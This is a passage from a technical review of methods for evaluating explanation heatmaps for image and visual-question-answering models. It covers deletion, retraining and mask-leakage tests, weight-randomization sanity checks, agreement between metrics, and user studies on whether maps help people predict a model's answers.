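They chose the blurred image because it disturbs the natural look of the input least, and they treat its better scores as support for that choice. But nobody knows what the correct scores are, so a higher insertion score is not evidence of a better test. A blurred photograph also retains information. The hydrant is still a red smudge, and the surroundings look like a street. Once a few sharp pixels return, the model can combine them with that context, which would raise the insertion score. A blank image removes the context but looks much less like a photograph. The choice of filling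 is therefore a compromise between leaving evidence in the image and making it unnatural. The best compromise may depend on the question, since blur hides small print better than it hides color.

### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They make a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average color. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so that the replaced areas are no longer unfamiliar to it, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy is a good result for the map, because it means the map found pixels whose information the new network could not recover from the rest of the image.

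On three datasets, and for every share of pixels removed, three popular methods did worse than a random ordering: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one). All three had seemed to work in tests without retraining. Two other methods did far better than random. Both compute gradients for several noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squares of those gradients and the other takes their variance.

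ROAR takes a lot of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 training runs in total. ROAR also gives one score for a whole method, so it can't be used to judge the map for a particular answer.

A more basic weakness is that the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that when accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. When accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information.

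This second case matters most for the model that answers "cow" when it detects grass. A faithful map highlights the grass. If the grass is removed from every image and the model is retrained, the new model can learn to recognize cows by their shape, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor score. An unfaithful map that highlights the cow also scores poorly, because the new model can still use the grass. ROAR therefore cannot distinguish the two maps, although an ordinary deletion test could. In VQA, the new model can also answer from the question alone, so its accuracy is unlikely to drop below what the language prior allows.

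Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial dataset that, on closer inspection, shows the same problem. Each example has 16 features, and feature number $i$ is

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon.$$

The label indicates whether $z$ is positive. Only four features contain any information about $z$, because $a_i$ is zero for the rest. All 16 contain some of the same disturbance $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is a little extra noise. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly given a bad ranking a good result.

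But the original model uses some of those 12 features. Suppose one feature is signal plus disturbance, 1 + 3 = 4, and another is only the disturbance, 3. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers the signal, 1. If the experimenter sets the second feature to 0, the model outputs 4 instead. The second feature contains no information about the label, yet the model's output depends on it. For this reason, the best linear model for Hooker and colleagues' data generally gives non-zero weights to the uninformative features. Once those features are removed, a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using only the four informative ones. Retraining thus correctly shows which features contain information about the label. The test without retraining correctly shows that the original model also relied on uninformative features, which is the relevant finding for faithfulness.

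### When the shape of the hole reveals the answer

Retraining also lets the network learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the removal step puts a gray patch on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can infer the class from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the test wrongly gives the good map a bad score.

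They express this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the correct class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the extra information the mask would give someone who already has the filled image.

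In the left-right example, identifying the class takes one bit of information. The remaining pixels add nothing once the mask is known, so the first term is 0. The mask determines the class, so the second term is 1. With a plain gray filling, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is 0. The total is therefore one bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the object is gone. If the filling hid the mask completely, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0, as it should be.

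Shape leakage may explain why gradient maps did worse than random ones in ROAR. Gradient maps often follow object edges, so their masks can trace an outline that a retrained network learns to recognize, while a random mask contains no information about the class.

Rong and colleagues therefore estimate each missing pixel from its neighbors and add a little noise, so that the boundary of the mask is hard to detect. Their procedure, ROAD ("remove and debias"), ranks methods more consistently than earlier tests did, whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first. They also report that retraining the network makes no significant difference to ROAD's results. Skipping retraining reduces computation by up to 99% and, more importantly for faithfulness, means the test uses the original network.

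The filling has its own weakness, because neighboring pixels often contain the same evidence as the removed ones. If the test removes scattered pixels from the hydrant, their red neighbors restore the color almost perfectly, and the score for "red" won't fall. Removing the whole hydrant as a solid block leaves only pavement and sky to copy from. ROAD is therefore likely to favor maps that highlight connected regions.

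### Random maps of equal area

A random map of equal area reveals how far a score reflects the mere removal of so many pixels. But there are many ways to choose random pixels, and Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that the choice can decide the outcome. They ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two kinds of random map. One removes pixels scattered over the image, and the other removes a single rectangle in a random place. These are the accuracies after retraining, where lower counts as better:

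| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

Neither map contains any information about the network, yet their scores differ by almost 57 points when 90% of the image is removed. A map may therefore beat scattered pixels only because it removes connected regions.

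Song and colleagues then blurred real maps, using a filter with no access to the image or the network. By the data processing inequality, such a filter cannot add information about the network to a map. Blurring still lowered the average accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Among unblurred maps, a measure of mask raggedness accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods.

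Some of the improvements may be real despite the inequality. If a map is a noisy estimate and important pixels tend to lie close together, smoothing can make its ranking more accurate without adding information. The random maps are clearer evidence of a bias towards connected regions because they contain no signal for smoothing to recover.

Blurring had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, so Grad-CAM probably has an advantage over pixel-level methods in ROAR and ROAD. Without retraining, the test may instead favor pixel-level methods. In the removal test by Lu and colleagues, Grad-CAM did worse than scattered random pixels, perhaps because scattered holes disrupt a network more than one solid hole does when it hasn't been trained on images with holes.

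A fairer control matches the real map in shape as well as area. The borrowed map that Morrison and colleagues used with people would work here too, and only the difference between the two deletion curves would count as evidence for the real map. This removes much of the bias caused by the map's texture, though a real map may still cause more damage because it covers the main object.

### Training a VQA model to accept missing objects

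Another remedy is to train the model on incomplete images from the start and then explain that model. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) did this for VQA in *VISFIS*, as part of a method that uses regions marked as important for the answer. For two of their datasets, the regions come from the programs or scene descriptions behind the questions, while those for VQA-HAT come from people. As in the work on HINT, the models receive object vectors, and "removing" an object means replacing every value in its vector with −1.

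VisFIS adds four goals to ordinary training. The model should answer correctly from the important objects alone, and its probabilities should be nearly uniform when only unimportant objects remain. Unimportant objects should also have little influence on its answer, and its explanation map should match the marked regions. Three tests correspond to the first three goals:

- Sufficiency is the model's accuracy when it has only the important objects.
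- Uncertainty is the average probability it gives its answer when it has only the unimportant ones, so lower is better.
- Invariance is how often its answer stays the same when random sets of unimportant objects join the important ones.

These tests differ from deletion and insertion because the marked regions, and not the model's own map, determine what to remove. They test the model's behavior. The table shows results for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. The last column gives accuracy on questions whose common answers differ from those in training:

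| Training | Sufficiency | Uncertainty (lower is better) | Invariance | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.82 | 55.17 | 77.89 | 71.37 | 36.80 |
| Random objects removed | 73.59 | 60.93 | 92.59 | 71.73 | 39.08 |
| Uncertainty goal only | 10.75 | 4.16 | 86.58 | 71.30 | 38.34 |
| VisFIS | 76.65 | 43.64 | 91.72 | 72.82 | 43.78 |

With ordinary training, the model answers fewer than half of the questions correctly from the important objects alone. This low sufficiency score seems to come mostly from the model's inexperience with missing objects, rather than from heavy reliance on irrelevant ones. Training with random objects removed, which uses no information about which objects matter, raises sufficiency by 25 points, and VisFIS adds only 3 more.

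The row for the uncertainty goal shows how training can distort these tests. The model trained for this goal became uncertain about nearly every incomplete image, including those that still contained the evidence. Yet it has a higher invariance score than the ordinary model, so a model can answer consistently on incomplete images without answering well.

VisFIS passes the control that HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning failed in the experiments by Shrestha and colleagues. When random regions replaced the marked ones, its accuracy with changed answers was 33.28%, lower than with ordinary training. On GQA and VQA-HAT too, VisFIS improved on ordinary training only with the real regions.

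Ying and colleagues also examined when a plausible map accompanies a correct answer. They sorted about 4 million predictions by the map's faithfulness, measured by how well the model's confidence held up with only the highest-ranked objects and how much it fell without them. Among the most faithful maps, the fitted curve gives about a 90% chance of a correct answer when the map agrees perfectly with the marked regions, and about 12.5% when it disagrees completely. Among the least faithful maps, plausibility had almost no connection with accuracy. A plausible map is therefore a sign of a correct answer only if separate evidence shows that the map is faithful. This finding is a correlation, and the faithfulness measure also depends on removing objects.

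The three tests were poor predictors of a model's accuracy when answer frequencies change. Across many models, ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the changed questions, and adding the three tests to the prediction lowered the correlation to 0.852. It is reasonable to want a model to pass the tests, but this result gives no reason to expect that a model that passes will perform better on new data.

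An advantage of VisFIS over ROAR is that people who deploy the VisFIS model can explain the same model they tested. But a retrained substitute is of little use to someone who wants to explain an existing model. The results also concern object vectors and may not carry over to pixels. Detected boxes often overlap, so removing a hydrant's vector can leave the hydrant partly visible in the box for the pavement.

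### Checking a map against random weights

One check on maps avoids damaged images by changing the model instead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue that a model's weights encode everything it has learned, so a map that explains the model should change when the weights do. For example, the gradient of the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compare the maps before and after. In a second test, they train a network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

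According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were insensitive to a model's weights and training data. This raises a concern about deletion tests, because Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion score in the study by Kares and colleagues and the best removal score on food photographs in the study by Lu and colleagues. Deleting the edges its maps highlight may quickly lower the score in many networks, whatever they have learned.

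Later work makes this verdict less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight check with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, with maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps from trained and random networks may both trace that object, because there is little else to trace. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that failing the check reflects a particular combination of method, network and task, and doesn't show that the method ignores weights in general.

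Passing the weight-randomization test is even weaker evidence. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), randomizing just the last layer reduced the rank correlation between the original and new Integrated Gradients maps to nearly zero. The paper suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, and noise alone can reduce a correlation to zero. Even a generator of meaningless patterns would pass if its random seed came from the weights.

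*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the check on an image-classification transformer and also found low similarity after randomization. This result supports the claim that the maps depend on the weights, but not the paper's broader suggestion that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

The check needs adapting for a vision-language model. With random weights the model would write nonsense, so the experimenter has to make both maps for the original answer. Randomizing the image encoder and the language model separately would also be informative. If the map for "red" barely changes when the image encoder has random weights, it can't be showing what the encoder learned about hydrants.

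### Whether the metrics agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked the tests themselves. They borrowed from psychological testing the requirement that a useful test at least give consistent results. They compared four kinds of maps and an edge detector on one small image classifier, replacing pixels with either the average color or random colors. One metric was deletion, starting with either the most or the least relevant pixels. The other changed one pixel at a time and measured the correlation between the change in the score and the pixel's weight in the map.

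To find out whether a metric ranks the maps in the same order for every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that all images give the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings might as well be random. If $D_o$ is 0.4 and $D_e$ is 0.5, for instance, alpha is only 0.2. They also checked whether different metrics gave high scores to the same maps.

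The metrics were sensitive to details such as what replaced the removed pixels, could be unreliable for individual maps, and didn't seem to measure the same thing. The study used only one classifier and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But similar disagreements have appeared in VQA, where Xing and colleagues and Bousselham and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about the same method.

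Rankings can be inconsistent across images even when the metric is sound, since one method may really be better for pictures of single objects and another for crowded scenes. But the inconsistency makes an average less useful for judging a particular picture. If method A beats method B on 55% of 10,000 images, the overall difference is statistically clear, but choosing A for any one image is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Someone who needs to trust the map for one answer should therefore test that map, with more than one filling for the removed pixels.

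Metrics will also inevitably disagree somewhat, because changing one pixel at a time and deleting pixels cumulatively measure different kinds of dependence. Their results can differ greatly when the image contains the same evidence twice.

### Two identical stop signs

Imagine a photograph of a junction with two identical stop signs and the question "What word is on the sign?" Assume that removing pixels causes no damage at all, so that the scores reflect only the evidence. They might be as follows:

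| Signs visible | Score for "stop" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Left only | 0.9 |
| Right only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.3 |

The 0.3 comes from the language prior. As with the two cows, each one is sufficient for the model by itself, so deleting either changes nothing, and only the pair is necessary.

Suppose one map highlights the left sign and another highlights both. Deleting the highlighted area leaves the score at 0.9 for the first map and lowers it to 0.3 for the second, so deletion favors the second. Showing only the highlighted area gives 0.9 for both. In a gradual insertion test, the first map may score higher, because it restores one complete sign while the second is still restoring parts of two. Hooker and colleagues point out that ROAR has the same difficulty, since accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is gone.

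One could divide the credit by averaging each sign's contribution over the orders in which the signs might appear, which is the idea behind SHAP, a widely used explanation method. Whichever sign appears first raises the score by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3. This is a fair way to share credit between two identical signs, but it would give the same result for models that work quite differently. One model might use the right sign only if the left is missing, while another might always combine the two. Both could produce the four scores in the table, although the map of the left sign is faithful to the first model and the map of both signs is faithful to the second.

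Replacing the right-hand sign with a yield sign might distinguish the two models, because the first would still answer "stop" while the second would have conflicting evidence. But the question would then be about a different photograph, and a model might treat two conflicting signs differently from two matching ones.

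## Whether maps help people predict the model

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. In a prediction test, people see a photograph and a question, with or without an explanation map, and predict either the model's answer or whether that answer will be right. The experimenters then compare the accuracy of people who had maps with that of people who didn't.

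In a prediction test, unlike the comparison and uncovering tests, the correct response is whatever the model answers. The model in the earlier example answers "cow" whenever it detects grass. People who have seen it handle cow photographs, each with an object detector's map highlighting the cow, would expect it to answer "horse" when a horse stands in a field. People who have seen faithful maps, which highlight the grass, have some reason to expect "cow". So a map may still give people the wrong idea of the model even if judges prefer it and people can easily answer the question from it.

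### Fifty rounds of practice with a VQA model

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, ran this test with HieCoAtt, one of the three models in Rajani's ensemble. They called the model Vicki. In one task, crowd workers predicted whether Vicki would answer a question correctly. In the other, they predicted its exact answer, choosing from the 1,000 it can give. They made both kinds of prediction without first seeing the answer.

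Each worker had one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. There were seven questions, and 280 workers made 28,000 predictions. For the exact-answer task, the researchers paired the questions with random photographs, so the object asked about was often missing from the picture. Vicki has to answer anyway, which reveals patterns in its answers. When asked about the color of something that isn't there, it tends to name the dominant color of the scene.

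Some workers learned after each practice photograph what Vicki had done, and others got no feedback. Some also saw an explanation, which took one of three forms: a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), its attention maps over the image and the words of the question, or a Grad-CAM map for its most confident answer. These are the results without any explanation:

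| Forecaster | Will the answer be right? | What will the answer be? |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast every time ("right" or "no") | 58.29% | 13.4% |
| Vicki's most common answer to each question | not applicable | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback on 50 photographs raised accuracy by 13 points on the easier task and 30 on the harder one. None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy on either task, whether workers saw them with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. The last condition is a good check on whether maps teach people something general about a model that they can still use without the maps.

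What workers learned from feedback helps explain this. They learned that Vicki usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture shows. When asked for the time, it answers "daytime" rather than a clock time. It counts people badly, going by the rough layout of the scene. Some of these habits come from the language prior, which a map of the image cannot show.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from maps. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that two people worked on each question in each condition, which makes 14 per group. The figures for the conditions without explanations are the same in both papers, so they probably come from the same people. If people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumed figure), the 95% margin of error for the difference between two such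 groups is about 9 points. A study of this size would detect an effect as large as that of feedback, but could easily miss a 5-point gain from maps.

The 2017 paper also shows that practice material can make a model seem predictable without helping people predict it. Some workers practiced on montages of 4 to 16 photographs for which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed 68.7% of the answers correctly during practice, compared with 49.3% for workers who practiced on single photographs. In the test, where everyone saw single photographs, the montage group scored 41.6% and the other group 51.1%. The researchers report a similar experience when they tried the maps themselves, finding it easy to see patterns that didn't exist.

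### The right region and the wrong answer

One worker commented that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly". Xing and colleagues found the same mismatch in newer models when they sorted maps by plausibility and correctness. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) studied how this mismatch misleads people.

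The researchers built a transformer-based VQA model and asked crowd workers to predict whether it would answer correctly. Workers were right 57.18% of the time without maps and 56.87% with the model's attention maps. To find out how workers used the maps, the researchers measured each map's relevance by its rank correlation with the human attention map for the same question. Workers expected a correct answer more often when the maps were more relevant.

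For this model, the relevance of the attention map was not a sign that the answer was correct. Average relevance was 0.32 when the answer was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one example, the map highlighted the truck for the question "What kind of truck is this?", but the model answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck. The map may have been entirely faithful, since a model can use the right region and misinterpret it. Workers went wrong by treating a map of the regions the model used as evidence of how well it had interpreted them.

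Ray and colleagues proposed a second map to warn users of such cases. They trained another network to predict whether the VQA model would fail, using the image, the question, the model's attention weights and its answer scores. They then applied Grad-CAM to this network's "failure" output to produce an error map, which highlights the regions that contributed to that prediction. In the truck example, the error map highlights the truck, so a user who sees that both maps cover the same region should doubt the answer.

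In the user study, the error map appeared together with one of two improved attention maps. One came from the single set of attention weights whose relevance best separated right answers from wrong ones. The other came from a network trained to imitate human attention maps. The table shows how often workers' forecasts were right:

| What workers saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
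|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 64.02% | 49.31% | 57.18% |
| Ordinary attention map | 63.16% | 49.56% | 56.87% |
| Selected attention map and error map | 59.53% | 60.42% | 60.00% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 65.21% | 55.06% | 60.13% |

The expected improvement given in the abstract is 30%, but the overall gain in this table is about 3 points. Workers shown the selected attention map and the error map were 11 points better at spotting failures but 4.5 points worse at recognizing successes. This is partly because they became more inclined to predict failure, but only partly, since the average of the two columns also rose by more than 3 points.

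Five workers judged each item, and their judgments aren't independent. The gain in the last row is about 2.5 standard errors if the judgments are treated as independent, but would be little more than 1 if each item were counted only once.

It is also unclear how much it helped to present the information as a map. The network behind the error map predicts failure with about 70% accuracy, while workers who saw its map reached only 60%. Simply warning them that the answer was probably wrong might have helped more. The error map also explains the network that predicts failures, not the VQA model, so even a perfect error map would not show which regions the VQA model had used.

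### An automatic stand-in for users

User studies are slow, so Ray and colleagues also designed a score that estimates how helpful a map would be. It follows from their finding about relevance. If people expect a correct answer when the map is relevant, a helpful attention map should be more relevant for right answers than for wrong ones. With $\bar r_c$ and $\bar r_w$ as the average relevance for correct and wrong answers, $s_c$ and $s_w$ as the standard deviations and $n_c$ and $n_w$ as the numbers of questions, the score is essentially

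$$z = \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r_w}{\sqrt{s_c^2/n_c + s_w^2/n_w}}.$$

The sign is reversed for error maps because they should cover the relevant region when the model fails. When users see both maps, the score uses the correlation between them, so it needs no human attention data.

The ordinary attention map had a $z$ score of 0.4, the selected map 3.87 and the error map 4.93. $z$ measures how certain it is that a difference exists, not how useful the difference is, and the same difference across four times as many questions would double it. With the 3,120 questions the researchers used, a score of 3.87 means that right and wrong answers differ in relevance by only about 0.14 standard deviations. If relevance is normally distributed, someone who judged it perfectly and used the best cut-off would still classify only about 53% of answers correctly, given an even mix of right and wrong ones.

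Ray and colleagues report a correlation above 0.97 between their score and people's accuracy. They drew subsets of the user study's questions with different levels of accuracy, computed the score for each subset and averaged within bins. Binning removes most of the noise, so the correlation doesn't show that the score predicts people's success on individual questions. The agreement is also partly built in, because if people go by relevance, they will do well on any subset in which relevance happens to track correctness. A stronger test would use the score to rank many new kinds of map before anyone had seen them. Only three of the four groups in the study saw maps. The scores for these groups, 0.57, 2.54 and 4.37, are in the same order as their accuracies, but the last two groups were almost equally accurate.

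The paper reports that the score is easy to cheat. A bright spot in the middle of every picture scores 2.35, well above the model's own attention map. A map that is centered when the failure network predicts success and random when it predicts failure scores 14.51. Like the highlighted words that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, this second map could help people predict the model without being faithful to it.

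### Guessing a hidden image

People usually want to predict a model to decide whether to rely on it. *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) studies that decision with a game. A VQA model secretly picks one image from a set of similar ones, and the player has to identify it by asking the model questions. Some of the answers are wrong, so the player has to work out which ones to trust.

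In one version, about 60 people in six teams played 206 games with 20 images each, and could give up points to see explanations. They won 47% of the games in which they did so at least once and 28% of the others. The share of games in which they requested explanations rose from 61.2% in the first half to 91.3% in the second. This shows that players wanted explanations, but not that explanations helped them win. Games with explanations came later on average, when players had more practice, and more determined players may have requested more explanations.

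A controlled version avoids this problem. In 1,469 games with five images each, 69 crowd workers alternated between sessions with and without explanations, apart from a control group that never had any. Some saw attention maps. Others saw the model's answers to five related questions, and a third group saw both. These are the shares of games they won:

| Type of explanation | With explanations | Same players without them |
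|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.67% | 64.92% |
| Answers to related questions | 71.48% | 64.54% |
| Both | 69.03% | 63.25% |

Attention maps alone had no significant effect. Answers to related questions helped most. Like the feedback that helped Vicki's observers, these answers show people more of what the model does. For example, a player who sees the model answer "skateboarder" to one question and contradict itself on the next can become suspicious without a heatmap.

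Before learning whether they had won, players also rated how helpful each explanation was. Overall, they won more often when they gave the top rating, but for attention maps alone the improvement was only slight. Other workers judged whether the explanations were correct for the hidden image. Players whose attention maps were judged incorrect won less often than players without explanations, but those whose maps were judged correct did not win more often.

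### Believing wrong predictions in image classification

Larger studies of this kind exist for image classification. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods, two of which produce heatmaps, in 19 studies with 950 crowd workers. In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For everyday objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

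Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when the predictions are wrong. Their results are compatible with this, but the task had no group without explanations, so people may simply be inclined to believe a model. In the 2017 study of Vicki, newcomers who saw no maps expected it to answer 75.46% of a random sample of questions correctly, but it answered only 61.52% correctly. A safer conclusion from Kim and colleagues' results is that the maps did little to help people notice errors.

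In a harder task, workers saw four candidate predictions for one photograph, each with its own map but no class name, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps for birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included the control that HIVE lacks. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw an explanation. One of the heatmaps came from a network that highlights the most eye-catching object and has no access to the classifier. Another, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the region that best preserves the classifier's score. The figures give participants' accuracy:

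| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The classifier got two thirds of these images wrong, and half of those were photographs altered on purpose to fool it. On unaltered everyday images, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, accuracy was 84.79% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.77% with a heatmap. But the map that ignores the classifier helped about as much, so the benefit probably came from directing attention to the object and not from information about the classifier. For dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, no heatmap improved on the confidence score, and Extremal Perturbation made people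 significantly less accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether three common automatic scores, which measure how well a map overlaps with a human-drawn box around the object, could predict which maps would help. The correlation with people's accuracy reached at most 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday images, and lay between −0.12 and 0.07 for every other combination. This is evidence against using overlap with a box as a substitute for a user study. The comparison did not include deletion and insertion, so the finding doesn't extend to them.

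### Faithful maps that people cannot read

The maps may have been faithful despite these results, because even an accurate map doesn't help people if they can't extract the information from it.

Results for BagNet, one of the classifiers in HIVE, are strong evidence that a more direct account of a model can be harder for people to use. BagNet scores small patches of a photograph separately for each class, adds up the scores and predicts the class with the highest total. A map of these scores therefore shows part of the actual calculation. Workers saw four such maps for a photograph of a bird and had to say which class the model had predicted. In principle, they only needed to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, while guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM maps, which involve more approximation,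 workers succeeded 69.2% and 53.6% of the time, respectively.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found signs that maps in VQA contain information people don't use. They trained a small network to predict Vicki's failures from the question and the Grad-CAM map, and it was right 73.14% of the time. A similar network given image features instead of the map was right 65% of the time. So the maps did contain clues to failure, but the network that used them had learned from tens of thousands of examples, while the workers had learned from 50. It is also unclear what the clues were. If Vicki's maps tend to be more scattered when it is about to fail, a network could use this to predict failure whether or not the maps mark the regions Vicki used.

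Sometimes the map doesn't contain the information needed to predict the model's answer. As with the truck, a faithful map can mark the right region without showing how the model interpreted it. A fairer test of a faithful map would use questions about what it does show, such as whether the answer would change if the grass were replaced with sand.

Some recent systems make their explanations easier to check. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, the model marks a box on the page and then answers using only the contents of that box. Seventeen participants could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones and could often recover the right answer from the explanation. The position of the box is a strong clue to whether the answer is right, unlike the relevance of the attention maps in the study by Ray and colleagues. On average,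 the box covered 70% of the area containing the answer when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong. People can also read the text in the box and see whether it answers the question. Restricting the model to the box lowers its accuracy. On one of the two datasets, the version that crops the page to the box answered 61% of questions correctly, against 80% for a comparable model without this restriction.

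Other recent studies with vision-language models measure related outcomes instead of prediction. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), ten participants rated how much highlighted regions helped them follow the model's reasoning, but they didn't have to predict what the model would do. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5 when the model had marked the correct region and 2.26 when it hadn't.

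*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) did ask people to judge whether a model's answer was right, but without showing them the image, as if they were blind or had only an audio connection. The explanations were text, not heatmaps. Adding a quality score to each explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The score combines how many of the explanation's visual details another model can confirm in the image with how well the explanation rules out other answers. Like the error map, the score gives people a separate assessment of the answer, in this case from a model with access to the image.
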